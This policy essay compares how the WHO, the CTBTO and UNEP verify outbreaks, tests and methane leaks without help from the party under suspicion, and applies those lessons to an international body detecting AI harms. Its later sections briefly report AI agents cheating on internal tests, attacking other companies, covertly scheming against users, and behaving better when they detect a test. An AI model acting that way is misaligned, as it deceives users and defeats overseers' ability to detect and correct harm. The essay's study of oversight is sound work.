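The Regulations set no penalty for ignoring a verification request. In 2025 the WHO sent 255 requests, and governments answered 61% of them within 24 hours, according to the latest WHO report, cited in *WHA79 Documents reveal fragmented nature of the WHO’s Work in Health Emergencies* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). The report did not explain what had happened to the other 100 or so. Medicus Mundi International, a network of health organisations, asked the WHO to account for them.

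Earlier figures are similar, although they don't measure quite the same thing. Hamblion reports that 66% of responses in 2022 arrived within 24 to 48 hours. *Public health event communication under the International Health Regulations (2005)* found evidence that 8 of 13 requests in the Western Pacific between 2006 and early 2017 received a reply within 24 hours.

A late reply doesn't prove that a government is hiding something, because the ministry may still be waiting for information such as test results from a district hospital. *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* predicted that delays would arise mainly at local and regional level, before a report reached the capital.

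A government can reply quickly and still tell the WHO little. In September 2019, Tanzania answered one request the same day but left out nearly everything the WHO had asked for.

### Tanzania in September 2019

By then, an Ebola epidemic had killed more than 2,000 people in the neighbouring Democratic Republic of the Congo, but Tanzania had never reported a case. On 10 September the WHO heard unofficially that a person with suspected Ebola had died in Dar es Salaam, Tanzania's largest city, and that the patient's contacts were in quarantine. It immediately asked the government to verify this. The next day it heard, again unofficially, that the national laboratory had found Ebola in the patient's sample. It also heard about a suspected patient in the northern city of Mwanza, who later tested negative, and then about a third suspected patient, in a Dar es Salaam hospital. The government sent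 the WHO no details about these patients.

The WHO told the public very little at first. On 12 September the WHO (2019) announced that it was looking into "a rumour" about a death from an unknown illness, and did not mention Ebola. It told governments more through its secure site. Internally, it rated the risk as very high for Tanzania, high for the region and low for the world. One reason was that it had no official information, so Tanzania's silence probably raised the rating.

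On 14 September Tanzania reported that two suspected patients had tested negative and that it had no confirmed cases of Ebola. It did not say what had made them ill. Two days later the WHO learned that Tanzania did not plan to have the tests repeated at a specialised laboratory abroad. On 18 September the WHO published Tanzania's denial and added that the government had not indicated a cause. On 19 September the WHO asked about a contact of the dead patient, reportedly in hospital. Tanzania replied the same day that it had no Ebola cases and no suspected patients "admitted anywhere".

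The WHO published its full account on 21 September, in *Cases of Undiagnosed Febrile Illness* (2019). Most of it is a dated list of what the WHO had heard and asked, and how Tanzania had replied. The WHO wrote that it could not suggest a cause because it had received no clinical data or results of tests for other diseases. It did not claim that Tanzania had Ebola or had broken the Regulations. It added that it knew of no signs of widespread transmission, credited Tanzania for its preparations, and advised other countries against restricting travel or trade.

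Publication was also easy to defend under Article 11, because Tanzanian newspapers had already covered the suspected case, the WHO had informed other governments, and people needed an account from someone other than the Tanzanian health ministry.

Some news coverage was less careful than the WHO had been. The German broadcaster DW, in *Tanzania 'not sharing' data on suspected Ebola* (2019), reported that the WHO had learned of "one confirmed and two suspected cases", although the positive test had only been reported unofficially. CIDRAP reported in *WHO pushes Tanzania on suspected Ebola cases* that the WHO had accused Tanzania of violating the Regulations. Lawrence Gostin, a health law scholar at Georgetown University, did call the refusal a violation of legal norms, according to the O'Neill Institute (2019), but he was speaking for himself, not for the WHO.

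Tanzania summoned the WHO's representative three days after the statement, Ng'wanakilala and Obulutsa (2019) reported in *Tanzania summons World Health Organization rep over Ebola complaint*. The top civil servant in its health ministry insisted that the tests were negative and saw "no need to reveal to the public another illness", according to The EastAfrican's *Tanzania fights Ebola case claims as WHO demands test results* (2019). The WHO's spokesperson conceded to the newspaper that sending samples to an outside laboratory was recommended but not required. On the day of the summons, the WHO still lacked the information it wanted, according to UN News' *Tanzania urged to provide more information on suspected Ebola case*.

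Publishing the unanswered questions did not quickly produce answers, but it gave doctors in neighbouring countries a reason to look out for unusual fevers. No Ebola outbreak followed in Tanzania, and the WHO had nothing to retract because it had described only what it had and had not been told.

The WHO moved faster in January 2025. On 10 January it received what it called reliable reports from sources inside Tanzania about suspected Marburg virus disease, an illness similar to Ebola. The WHO told governments on 13 January and the public a day later, when it knew of nine suspected cases and eight deaths but had no official test results. Tanzania's health minister at first denied there was an outbreak. The president declared one on 20 January, after a laboratory confirmed a case, according to the WHO (2025).

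### The first weeks of COVID-19

On 31 December 2019, the WHO found a notice from the health authorities in the Chinese city of Wuhan about a cluster of pneumonia cases, along with a post about it on ProMED, an online outbreak bulletin. The WHO asked China to verify the reports on 1 January and got a substantive reply on 3 January, later than the International Health Regulations allow. On 5 January, it informed governments through its secure site and published a notice about 44 patients.

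That notice came quickly, but it repeated the Chinese investigators' preliminary finding of no evidence of significant transmission between people. China confirmed such transmission only on 20 January. Chinese laboratories had also sequenced the virus's genome days before a team in Shanghai published it on 11 January. Freedom to publish doesn't help a body much if almost all its information comes from the party it is checking.

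The WHO had openly criticised Tanzania three months earlier, but it did not do the same with China. The Associated Press later obtained recordings of internal meetings in which WHO officials complained that China was sharing too little information. In public, the organisation praised China, because officials hoped that praise would bring more data. Criticism had not worked quickly in Tanzania either, so the two cases don't show which approach is better. But public praise has the added drawback that people may take it as a sign that the information is complete.

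The WHO declared an international emergency over COVID-19 on 30 January 2020. In May 2021 the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which the WHO had set up at its member states' request, concluded that the WHO could have done so by 22 January. The panel recommended that the WHO have explicit authority to publish information about outbreaks with pandemic potential immediately, without a government's prior approval, and be able to investigate in any country at short notice.

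The Regulations already require consultation, not approval. The panel's proposal would still have made a substantial difference, because the WHO could have published first instead of having to wait for news to come out elsewhere. The power to investigate might have mattered more in January 2020, because it could have given the WHO its own evidence on whether the virus was spreading between people.

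### What governments changed in 2024

The member states amended the Regulations in June 2024. The WHO's *Article-by-Article compilation of proposed amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2023) lists their proposals, and its *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) sets out the amendments they adopted.

| Subject | 2005 text | Proposal | 2024 text |
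|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting the state before acting on unofficial reports | Required | Drop the requirement (US) | Still required |
| Time for a state to accept an offer of help | No limit | 48 hours, after which silence counts as refusal (US) | No limit |
| Sharing with other states after a refusal | WHO "may" share | WHO "shall" share immediately, whatever the state's views (US) | WHO "should" share, taking the state's views into account |
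| The state's role before the WHO releases information | WHO consults it | WHO only informs it (US, New Zealand) | WHO consults it |
| Telling the public | WHO "may", under the conditions in Article 11 | WHO "shall", under the same conditions (US, Malaysia) | Unchanged |
| Alert below the level of an emergency | None | Create one (India, South Korea, the US and others) | None |

The main change to the rules on withheld information was from "may" to "should" in Article 10. When a state refuses the WHO's help and the risk is serious, the WHO now needs a reason not to tell other governments about the event. The rules on telling the public did not change. Even the US and Malaysian proposal would have kept the condition that other information about the event is already public, so it fell short of what the Independent Panel wanted.

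Governments also left out a proposal that states and the WHO should "exercise precaution", particularly with unknown pathogens. The experts who reviewed the proposals had been wary of it. The WHO's *Reference document* (2023) records their view that measures under the Regulations should rest on evidence, but that an outbreak may require action before there is enough evidence. They also advised against making the WHO's recommendations binding, partly because voluntary advice might work better in an emergency.

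The amendments took effect for most states on 19 September 2025. Eleven states rejected them, according to Ramakrishnan. One was the United States, which had proposed much of the stronger wording under an earlier administration and has since left the WHO. At its eightieth session, the World Health Assembly will review how the amended rules work, under the resolution that adopted them, *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies* (2024).

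### Protecting people who report

The WHO receives unofficial reports only if people dare to make them. Sara Davies, who studies the politics of global health, has found that the WHO struggles to protect its right to receive reports from non-state sources.

The International Health Regulations give little protection to people who report outbreaks. Article 9 requires the WHO to share the information it receives with states, and lets it keep the source confidential only where this is "duly justified". The Regulations require respect for human rights in general terms, but do not specifically forbid governments from punishing doctors who report outbreaks. In Wuhan, the ophthalmologist Li Wenliang warned colleagues about the new pneumonia in a private chat on 30 December 2019. Four days later, the police made him sign a reprimand for spreading false statements.

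In its statements on Tanzania, the WHO did not name its sources, citing only "unofficial reports" or "in-country sources". Leaving out names may not be enough to protect sources. Probably only a handful of people knew the result of a particular test at the national laboratory in September 2019, so mentioning the result could have put them under suspicion. An AI company's employee who described an internal log to an international body would run a similar risk, because the company can often see who opened the file.

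### Applying the rules to an AI developer

The thirty patients with internal bleeding might count as an "event" under the Regulations, which define disease as a harmful medical condition "irrespective of origin or source". The WHO would then have to consult Chile, Kenya and Portugal, where the patients are, and these states would have little reason to hide the cases. But the developer holds the missing evidence, and Article 10 gives the WHO no right to question the developer if it is based in California.

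Other parts of the Regulations fit even less well. States must report contaminated goods that cross borders, but "goods" means tangible products, and an AI assistant is not one. An emergency declaration requires a risk from the international spread of disease, and bleeding doesn't pass from person to person, although the same wrong dose could reach patients in any country where people use the assistant. The WHO would probably have to rely on its general power to publish health information. If AI agents broke into a company's computers and harmed nobody's health, the Regulations would not apply.

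An AI body could copy the WHO's method more easily than its legal powers. It could send a developer a dated request that sets out what it has heard, and later publish the request and any reply. As in Tanzania, such a statement would remain accurate even if the suspicion turned out to be wrong. But a developer's failure to reply would mean less than a government's, because states have agreed to answer the WHO within 24 hours, whereas a developer may have no duty to answer an international body. The AI body should therefore be more careful about treating silence as a sign of danger.

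It would be a mistake to copy the WHO's condition that information must already be public for AI incidents. Journalists usually notice when a hospital fills with feverish patients, but they are less likely to notice that thirty people in three countries each asked an AI assistant about a dose. An international body may be the first to connect the cases. The advantage for those who report early is more promising to copy. A developer that reported promptly could get a short period of confidentiality, provided that the body could end it once people were in danger.

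An AI body would also find it harder than the WHO does to check a denial. The SARS virus spread to countries whose laboratories could study it without China's help. People can use an AI model from anywhere, but it usually stays on servers that its developer controls, and the developer can replace it overnight.

States could avoid part of the problem by accepting the duty themselves. A developer's home government would have to answer an international body's request within a fixed time, using its own laws to obtain the information from the company, much as a health ministry gets test results from hospitals. This would take a treaty, and governments might protect their leading AI companies as they have protected their tourist industries. But if a government failed to answer, the body could say so publicly and cite the government's promise to answer.

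## Evidence gathered without the responsible party

An international body depends less on the party it is checking if it can collect physical evidence itself. In January 2020 the WHO knew little about the new coronavirus beyond what China told it, but it can arrange laboratory tests of a suspect medicine. The nuclear test-ban organisation in Vienna (CTBTO) uses sensors around the world to look for secret bomb tests, and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) searches satellite images for methane leaks.

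### Testing the product

In the summer of 2022 a kidney specialist at The Gambia's only teaching hospital noticed an unusual number of children with acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. They had fevers, vomited and passed little or no urine. *Causes and risk factors for an acute kidney injury outbreak among children* dates these cases from 24 June to 26 July. On 21 June a shipment of children's syrups had arrived from Maiden Pharmaceuticals, a company in the Indian state of Haryana.

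Syrups were an obvious suspect. Diethylene glycol, a chemical used in antifreeze and brake fluid, is cheaper than the harmless liquids that belong in syrups, and it destroys the kidneys. It killed 107 people in the United States in 1937 and has caused at least 15 major outbreaks of poisoning since, according to *Protective factors against acute kidney injury in children*, so laboratories knew what to look for. The Gambian health ministry and the WHO tested 23 samples of medicines and found diethylene glycol and a related poison, ethylene glycol, in four imported syrups, according to Medical Dialogues (2023).

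On 4 October the Gambian regulator recalled all of Maiden's products, according to OSAC, a US State Department body that gives security advice to Americans abroad. The next day the WHO published *Medical Product Alert N°6/2022* (2022), which named the four syrups and Maiden, listed the lot numbers and told people not to use the products. The WHO wrote that the syrups contained "unacceptable amounts" of both poisons but gave no concentrations, so other laboratories had no figures to compare with their own.

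The WHO alert calls Maiden the "stated manufacturer", which is all one can establish from a label. Its only statement about the company's cooperation was that Maiden had "not provided guarantees" about the syrups' safety and quality. This was accurate whether Maiden had refused, stalled or not yet finished its own tests.

The alert did not mention the children who had died, but Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the WHO's Director-General, told a press briefing that the syrups were "potentially linked" to kidney injuries and 66 deaths, according to Rising Kashmir. The WHO was firm about the syrups' contents because laboratories had measured them, but it was tentative about whether the syrups had caused the injuries and deaths.

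The WHO sends such alerts to the health authorities of all 194 member states, according to *WHO urges action to protect children from contaminated medicines* (Consulate General of St Kitts and Nevis in Toronto). Ghana's regulator wrote to health workers a day after the alert. *Substandard (Contaminated) Paediatric Medicines Identified in WHO Region of Africa* (Ghana FDA, 2022) explains that none of the four syrups was registered in Ghana but that traders might have imported them illegally. The regulator increased its border checks. With only a general warning about children's syrups, its inspectors would not have known which bottles to look for.

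In October India's health ministry asked the WHO for evidence that the syrups had caused the deaths. Haryana's authorities stopped production at Maiden's factory after inspectors found breaches of manufacturing rules, but Maiden denied that its products were at fault. In December India's drug controller, V. G. Somani, wrote to the WHO that a government laboratory had tested samples of the same four products and found neither poison. He complained that the WHO's announcement had damaged the reputation of Indian medicines around the world. The WHO stood by its alert, citing results from laboratories in Ghana and Switzerland.

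The Indian and WHO results don't necessarily contradict each other, because the laboratories tested different bottles. India tested control samples, which a manufacturer keeps from each batch, while the WHO tested medicines found in The Gambia. Clean control samples raise the question of where the poison got in, which matters for deciding who was to blame. But the contaminated bottles were dangerous either way, so parents in The Gambia didn't need to know the source before throwing the syrup away.

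Stronger evidence on the cause of the deaths came in March 2023, five months after the alert, when scientists from The Gambia and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published *Acute Kidney Injury Among Children Likely Associated with Diethylene Glycol–Contaminated Medications* (Bastani, Jammeh and colleagues). Their investigation "strongly suggests" that imported, contaminated medicines led to the cluster of kidney injuries, according to The Business Standard's *US CDC concludes cough syrups likely to blame for children's deaths*. Even this paper's title describes the link only as "likely". If the WHO had waited for a causal study before naming the syrups, more families might have used them through the winter.

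The WHO issued another alert about Indian syrups in 2025, and this time the Indian government supplied the evidence. *WHO raises alert over DEG-contaminated cough syrups in India* (Eglovitch, 2025) reported that on 30 September the WHO picked up signs of local clusters of illness and child deaths. At least 20 children had died, according to the BBC. On 8 October India's drug regulator told the WHO that it had found diethylene glycol in at least three syrups, and the WHO issued *Medical Product Alert N°5/2025* (2025) five days later.

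Lokmat Times reported that by then state authorities had halted production at the factories and begun a recall, and that India had assured the WHO that the contaminated medicines had not left the country. Sresan Pharmaceuticals made the best-known syrup, Coldrif. According to The Tribune, Sresan lost its licence and its owner was in custody.

The 2025 alert came 13 days after the first signal. In The Gambia, ten weeks passed between the last of the specialist's early cases and the alert. The two outbreaks differ in many ways, but one advantage in 2025 was that the authority with the test results also had power over the factories. In 2022, the WHO could name Maiden without the help of such an authority, but it could not close the factory.

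Testing also depends on someone suspecting the product and finding a bottle of it. The WHO can rely on tests by other laboratories. In April 2023, it warned about a syrup in the Marshall Islands after Australia's medicines regulator had tested samples, according to The Quint. Tracing a bottle to its maker can be harder than testing it. A contaminated syrup found in Cameroon in 2023 named a British company on its label, but the British regulator found that no such company existed. The WHO's alert, which appears in the Malta Medicines Authority's *Substandard (contaminated) Syrup Medicines*, again noted that the stated manufacturer had provided no guarantees. That phrase does not prove that a company refused to answer.

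### A network of sensors

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions. It is not yet in force because several states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. But the CTBTO in Vienna, the organisation meant to verify the treaty, already runs most of its International Monitoring System, which will have 337 stations and laboratories when complete.

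Seismic stations record vibrations in the ground. Other stations detect sound waves in the oceans and very low-frequency sound in the air. Radionuclide stations draw air through filters to catch radioactive particles, and some also measure radioactive xenon, a gas that can seep out of an underground nuclear test. The stations send their data to Vienna, where analysts work out when and where an event took place and pass the results to member states.

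The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. On 12 February 2013, more than 90 seismic stations picked up a tremor near the country's test site. Member states had the first results in little more than an hour, before North Korea announced the test. The vibrations looked like those of an explosion, but a large enough conventional explosion could have produced similar ones. In April, a station in Japan detected xenon in proportions that fitted a nuclear explosion in February. After the 2009 test, the network found no radioactive trace.

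The treaty leaves the final judgement about what an event was to the member states. The CTBTO can report an explosion-like tremor at a known test site, but governments decide whether to call it a nuclear test and how to respond. This protects the organisation's reputation for neutrality, but the public may have to rely on governments with their own interests for the most important conclusion.

On 8 August 2019 an explosion killed at least five nuclear engineers at a Russian naval test site near Nyonoksa, a village on the White Sea. Russian officials said the engineers had been testing a rocket with "isotope power sources", while outside experts suspected a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Radiation briefly rose in the nearby city of Severodvinsk. According to The Moscow Times (2019), the CTBTO announced on 10 August that four of its stations had detected an event coinciding with the explosion.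 The stations recorded vibrations and sound, which could not show whether radioactive material had escaped.

Data from the two nearest radionuclide stations, Dubna and Kirov, might have answered that question, but both stations stopped sending data on 10 August. According to The Fiji Times, the CTBTO designs the network but each country operates the stations on its own territory, so Russia operated both. Lassina Zerbo, the head of the CTBTO, made the outage public on 18 August and posted a simulation of how a plume might have spread. The Moscow Times reported that the stations had gone offline just before any particles were likely to reach them.

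Russia told the CTBTO that the stations had "communication and network issues", according to Dawn's *Global network's nuclear sensors went offline after mystery blast*. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, added that sending data was voluntary and that the accident was not the organisation's business. Both claims had some basis, because the treaty was not in force and the network exists to detect nuclear tests, which this was not.

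More stations stopped sending data. A timeline by the University of Vienna (2019) adds Bilibino, in Russia's far north-east, and Zalesovo, in southern Siberia. Bushuev and Lasica (2019), in *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?*, counted five silent stations and quoted experts who did not believe the outages were a coincidence. RFE/RL reported that two stations were working again by 20 August.

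The title of a 2019 guest post on the specialist blog Arms Control Wonk, *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures*, puts the suspicion in terms of probability. Suppose that the Dubna and Kirov stations are each out of service 5% of the time. If their faults occur independently, both will be out together 0.25% of the time, or one day in 400. But if they shared an operator or a data link, a single failure could have silenced both. The timing was suspicious, but it didn't prove that Russia had switched the stations off.

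Zerbo did not accuse Russia of doing so. He said publicly which stations were not sending data, where the plume might have gone, and that the CTBTO was working with the operators on the problem. The WHO's statement on Tanzania a month later was similar in form. In both cases, readers could see that important evidence was missing and draw their own conclusions.

Other sources helped clarify what had exploded. On 26 August Russia's own weather service named the radioactive isotopes it had found in Severodvinsk. According to the University of Vienna's timeline, they were signs of a reactor accident. In October the United States declared that a nuclear reaction had occurred while Russia was recovering a nuclear-powered missile from the sea. A government therefore made the public finding, as the treaty intends for nuclear tests, and the CTBTO did not have to make one.

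In the Nyonoksa case, the network failed at stations that Russia, the party under suspicion, controlled. Russia could not have kept every foreign station from recording the seismic waves, which cross borders in minutes. But radioactive particles thin out and decay as they travel, so a gap of a few days at the nearest stations can lose evidence that more distant ones cannot replace. The CTBTO could not send inspectors instead, because the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force.

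### Satellites and methane

UNEP's Methane Alert and Response System (MARS) uses satellites to look for large leaks of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas and the main component of natural gas. It began as a pilot in 2023 and at first notified only oil and gas facilities. In 2026 UNEP extended it to coal mines and waste sites.

UNEP's *MARS Frequently Asked Questions* explains how satellites trace methane to its source. Those with a wide view find regions with unusually high methane, and those with sharper images then identify the particular facility. Methane absorbs sunlight at certain wavelengths, so it leaves a mark in the light that the ground reflects. Some minerals and buildings leave similar marks, and software that searches for plumes produces many false alarms.

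UNEP therefore has people check what the software finds. According to *Operational machine learning for remote spectroscopic detection of CH4 point sources* (Růžička, Mateo-García and colleagues, 2025), at least two analysts verify each detection independently, and a third must confirm it before UNEP notifies anyone. They look at the wind, at maps of pipelines and wells, and at images of the same place on other days, since a plume changes with the wind and a mineral deposit does not. In its first eleven months, the software processed about 25,000 satellite scenes. Analysts confirmed 2,851 leaks, and UNEP sent 834 notifications.

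UNEP aims to send a notice within 15 days of the observation. The notice goes to a contact the government has chosen for this purpose or, if there is none, to the country's representative at UNEP. The operator also gets a copy if it belongs to UNEP's partnership of oil and gas companies. Otherwise, UNEP asks the government to pass the notice on. Each notice includes the exact coordinates, the time, the likely source and operator, an estimate of the leak's size with its margin of error, and images of the plume.

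UNEP publishes the satellite data on each leak 30 days after detection, whether or not it sent a notice, and needs nobody's agreement to do so. It also publishes any feedback about the plume from the government or operator. The delay gives analysts time to check the data and operators time to explain or repair the leak. Because the same deadline applies to every leak, a company can't easily claim that UNEP has singled it out.

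UNEP cannot make anyone reply. In November 2024, it reported that it had sent 1,200 notifications over two years and that only 1% had received a response (UNEP 2024). By June 2026, it had issued more than 5,000 alerts in 33 countries, and the response rate had risen to 13% (UNEP 2026). A response means that someone has investigated the alert and sent information back, not just acknowledged it.

The improvement is real, but its size is hard to measure because the 2024 and 2025 figures use different methods. The 2024 figure is a share of notifications. New Energy World's *More tools launched to get a grip on methane emissions* (2026) explains that UNEP calculated the 2025 figure as the share of sources with alerts that had received a response. A single reply about a pipeline that has leaked ten times could therefore count differently in each year. UNEP also recruited more government contacts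 and offered technical help during these years, so the rise can't be attributed to publication alone.

In 2025 UNEP alerted the United States to 350 sources, more than any other country, and received responses for 2% of them, according to Baker (2026), in *UN satellite programme curbs more than 40 methane ‘super-emitters’ since 2023*. Turkmenistan responded for 21%, and Argentina, Mexico and Brazil for all of theirs. Low rates do not necessarily mean indifference, since some governments lack the technical means to investigate, but that explanation is less convincing for the United States.

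The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy policy, recommends in *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System* that a government contact the operator within two days of receiving the most urgent notices and complete the whole process in 30 days. These deadlines are voluntary. The agency also says governments should have clear legal authority, which UNEP lacks, to demand answers and repairs from operators.

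On 12 November 2026 UNEP announced that 13 countries had reached a response rate of at least 80%, its target for countries by 2030. It had also confirmed action on 46 major sources of methane since the system began, including a decades-long leak in Algeria, according to Business News This Week's *UNEP, nations show real progress on reducing methane emissions* (2026). That is few compared with the more than 1,500 oil and gas sources UNEP had sent notices about by early 2026.

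*Three years of UNEP's Methane Alert and Response System* (Irakulis-Loitxate, Demeter and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the methane plumes for which UNEP received feedback came from short events that the operator had permission for, such as planned work or an emergency release. Many plumes are therefore neither accidents nor violations. A satellite can measure how much gas is escaping, but it can't show whether a worker opened the valve on purpose, so UNEP still needs the operator to explain the cause. But if the operator claims to have repaired the leak, UNEP can check that claim against later images.

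Naming the operator can also be difficult. In 2026 UNEP published a list of the 50 largest sources, topped by a site in Chile that was probably a landfill. Baker matched the site's coordinates to a landfill run by a subsidiary of the Spanish company Urbaser. UNEP did not confirm the operator, and Urbaser did not respond to Baker. Publishing an exact location can therefore have nearly the same effect as naming the operator, even if the publishing body is not sure who the operator is.

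The method works badly under clouds, over water and dense forest, and in the far north, where there is little sunlight. A country may therefore have no detections because it is cloudy, even if it has leaks. The method also misses leaks below a certain size, and many small leaks can add up to more than a few big ones.

### What this means for AI

An international body could test an AI assistant much as the WHO tested the syrups. To investigate the bleeding in the thirty patients, it could buy ordinary subscriptions in Chile, Kenya and Portugal and ask the assistant about the blood-thinning drug. It would not need the developer's help, though the developer could close the accounts if the tests broke its terms of use.

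A contaminated bottle stays contaminated, so investigators could still test lot ML21-199, one of the Gambian batches, months after the alert if someone had kept a bottle. An AI assistant, however, can change overnight and keep the same name. If its developer then invited experts to test it, they might get the right dose every time. The dispute would resemble the one over India's control samples, except that there might be nobody outside the company who still had the version the patients used.

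The body would therefore have to test quickly and keep complete, dated records, preferably while a second laboratory runs the same tests. Its position would be better if anyone could download the model's weights, because the body's own copy would not change.

Chemists also had a standard to apply, the accepted limit of 0.1% for diethylene glycol in such medicines. A laboratory can therefore call a syrup substandard without knowing whether anyone has died. There is no comparable international limit for how often an AI assistant may recommend a dangerous dose. A body that found three wrong answers in a thousand would have to publish that rate and explain why it considered the rate dangerous. If it only called the rate "unacceptable", the developer could ask what standard it had applied.

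None of this helps with an unreleased model, such as OpenAI's internal model in the Hugging Face case, because outsiders cannot buy access to it. An outside body may have to rely on evidence from the developer's employees, or from the victims if the model has acted on other people's systems.

No sensor network covers AI activity. Seismometers in other countries can detect a nuclear explosion, but an AI agent that cheats in a company's internal test may leave traces only on that company's computers. Once agents attack somebody else, the victim has records too, as Hugging Face did. Companies that host websites, software and AI models could agree to send such records to an international body. Comparing the records might reveal that the same agents were probing several companies.

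Such a network could have the same weakness that Nyonoksa exposed. Microsoft, Google and Amazon run much of the world's cloud computing and also develop AI models, so a company could end up operating the sensors meant to detect its own agents. Collecting overlapping records from companies in several countries would be safer, because no single company could then hide an attack by withholding its data.

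The CTBTO could notice that the Dubna and Kirov stations had stopped sending data because it expected data from them. Developers don't regularly send safety data to an international body, so such a body can't tell an uneventful month from one in which a developer hid an incident. If developers agreed to report at fixed intervals, even when they had nothing to report, the body could notice a missing report. Like the outage in Russia, a missing report would still only be a reason to ask questions.

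The methane system would be easier to copy, at least for AI activity that leaves public traces, such as malicious code in a public software library. A body could send its evidence to the developer and the developer's government, then publish it after a fixed period whether or not they reply. Thirty days would be far too long for an assistant that is giving patients ten times the right dose, so dangerous cases would need a shorter deadline. The body could also publish how often each developer replies. But it would first need to check that the system belonged to that developer, because an AI agent can't be located on a map as a methane leak can.

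## How AI harm can be detected from outside

Before an international body can test an AI assistant or write to its developer, someone has to notice that the assistant is hurting people. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the path from a harm to an entry in a public database as a funnel. Someone must detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the case must fit the database's definition of an incident.

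The thirty patients with internal bleeding could be missed at any of these steps. Bleeding is a well-known side effect of blood thinners, so a doctor who doesn't ask how a patient chose the dose will record an ordinary overdose. A patient may have deleted the conversation. A hospital may report the case to a drug safety agency whose form has no question about AI.

A body without the developer's records has seven main ways to learn about such cases. The delays in the table are rough estimates and vary a lot from case to case.

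| Channel | What it can show | Delay | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| News monitoring | That a harm has become public, and what kind of harm it is | Days after the first article, which may come months after the event | Harms that journalists don't cover |
| Reports from users and victims | What the system told or did to particular people | Minutes to months | People who don't notice, don't suspect AI or don't speak up |
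| Logs of affected third parties | What an agent did on their systems, and when | None, if someone is watching the logs | Who ran the agent, and why it acted |
| Tests of public models | That a fault exists and that others can reproduce it | Hours to days, once testers know what to ask | Unreleased models and unsuspected faults |
| Population surveys | How common an experience is | Weeks to months | Rare harms |
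| Whistleblowers | What the company knew and how it reacted | Unpredictable | Whatever the source hasn't seen |
| National authorities | Documents and answers that a company must provide by law | Days to years | Companies outside their jurisdiction; other bodies may never see the files |

### What the news picks up

The OECD's monitor gets its news articles from Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. According to the OECD, about 1,000 events a day involve AI. A small language model discards those that seem unrelated to harm, and a larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.

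The models then classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. If two of three articles describe only a possible harm, the event is labelled a "hazard" even if the third reports an "incident". Another model uses three articles from different outlets to write the summary and fill in details such as the country and type of harm. Finally, the software finds the ten most similar entries in the monitor, and a model determines whether the new event belongs with one of them.

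The version of this method that the OECD had published by September 2025 used only OpenAI's language models. The OECD therefore relied partly on OpenAI's models to determine whether a story about OpenAI counted as an incident. This may not have distorted the results, but a body that may have to name developers would do better to use models from several companies.

The monitor runs every day and covers events from one to four days earlier. That is fast enough for a dramatic event, but the OECD warns that articles published after the four days are likely to be treated as a separate event. A scandal that emerges over several months may therefore look like several incidents.

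The monitor held about 13,664 incidents and hazards by late February 2026, according to the OECD. That month, the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted media reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. Some themes' share of the coverage grew, some shrank, and other themes came and went. These shares can mislead because each depends on how much coverage the other themes get. If stories about deepfakes double while stories about medical advice stay level, the share for health falls even if no fewer patients were harmed.

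The total number of reports is hard to interpret too. TIME reported in January 2026 that reports in the AI Incident Database, an independent collection that also draws mainly on the press, grew 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, partly because the media were paying more attention to AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that journalists may also stop covering individual failures as AI becomes routine, which would bias the total the other way. The paper suggests that this under-reporting is much the larger effect, but doesn't measure either. A body should therefore give more weight to a cluster of similar cases than to a rising total.

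Coverage also depends on who was hurt and who made the system. A shocking chatbot answer to an English-speaking American has a good chance of entering an incident database, especially if it spreads on social media. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with companies' financial disclosures, cautions that these databases overrepresent large developers from English-speaking countries. The paper links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. OpenAI's fame and huge number of users may explain much of that.

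### What people report themselves

Users sometimes publish evidence long before a journalist takes an interest. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched the social network X for signs of "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its users or developer don't share. They collected only posts with an image or a link to a shared conversation, so they could read what the system had written. They identified 698 incidents of scheming or related behaviour between October 2025 and March 2026, from more than 183,000 transcripts.

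Monthly incidents grew 4.9-fold over that period, while posts discussing scheming grew only 1.7-fold. More discussion therefore doesn't fully explain the rise, though growing use of AI agents might. The 698 incidents also don't measure how often models scheme, because the sample includes only posts that matched the search terms, and most users never post anything.

Links to shared conversations are stronger evidence than screenshots, but screenshots can show an agent working on someone's computer, where there may be no conversation to link to. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think a system like theirs could detect signs of an incident within minutes. It would miss the most successful deceptions, because a user has to notice a deception before posting about it.

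Patients are less likely than programmers to post their conversations with AI systems on X. An international body could ask hospitals and poison centres to add a question to their forms about whether the patient followed advice from an AI system and, if so, which one. The answers would have helped to connect the cases of bleeding in Chile, Kenya and Portugal.

Some victims can hardly report harm themselves. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 AI incidents involving children and found that every account came from someone other than the child, such as a journalist, a regulator or a party to a lawsuit. It also argues that incident databases undercount harms that build up slowly, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, because there is rarely a single event to report.

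A population survey can find some of these harms because it reaches people who would never have filed a report. If one adult in 20 feels unable to cope without a chatbot, a survey of 2,000 adults should find about 100 of them. But if an assistant's advice has injured one adult in 100,000, the same survey will almost certainly find nobody. Surveys also depend on people knowing that AI was involved, and few people remember which version of a model they used.

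### Tests, insiders and authorities

Tests of public models work best when testers can base their questions on a complaint. Suppose an assistant gives a dangerous dose in one answer out of 1,000. Testers who ask 300 questions have a 74% chance of missing the error. They would need about 3,000 questions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A model may also behave better when it detects a test.

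A whistleblower can give an international body information that no test can reveal, such as when managers first heard about a problem. But one employee rarely knows everything that happened, and outsiders may have no way to check the employee's account without the company's documents.

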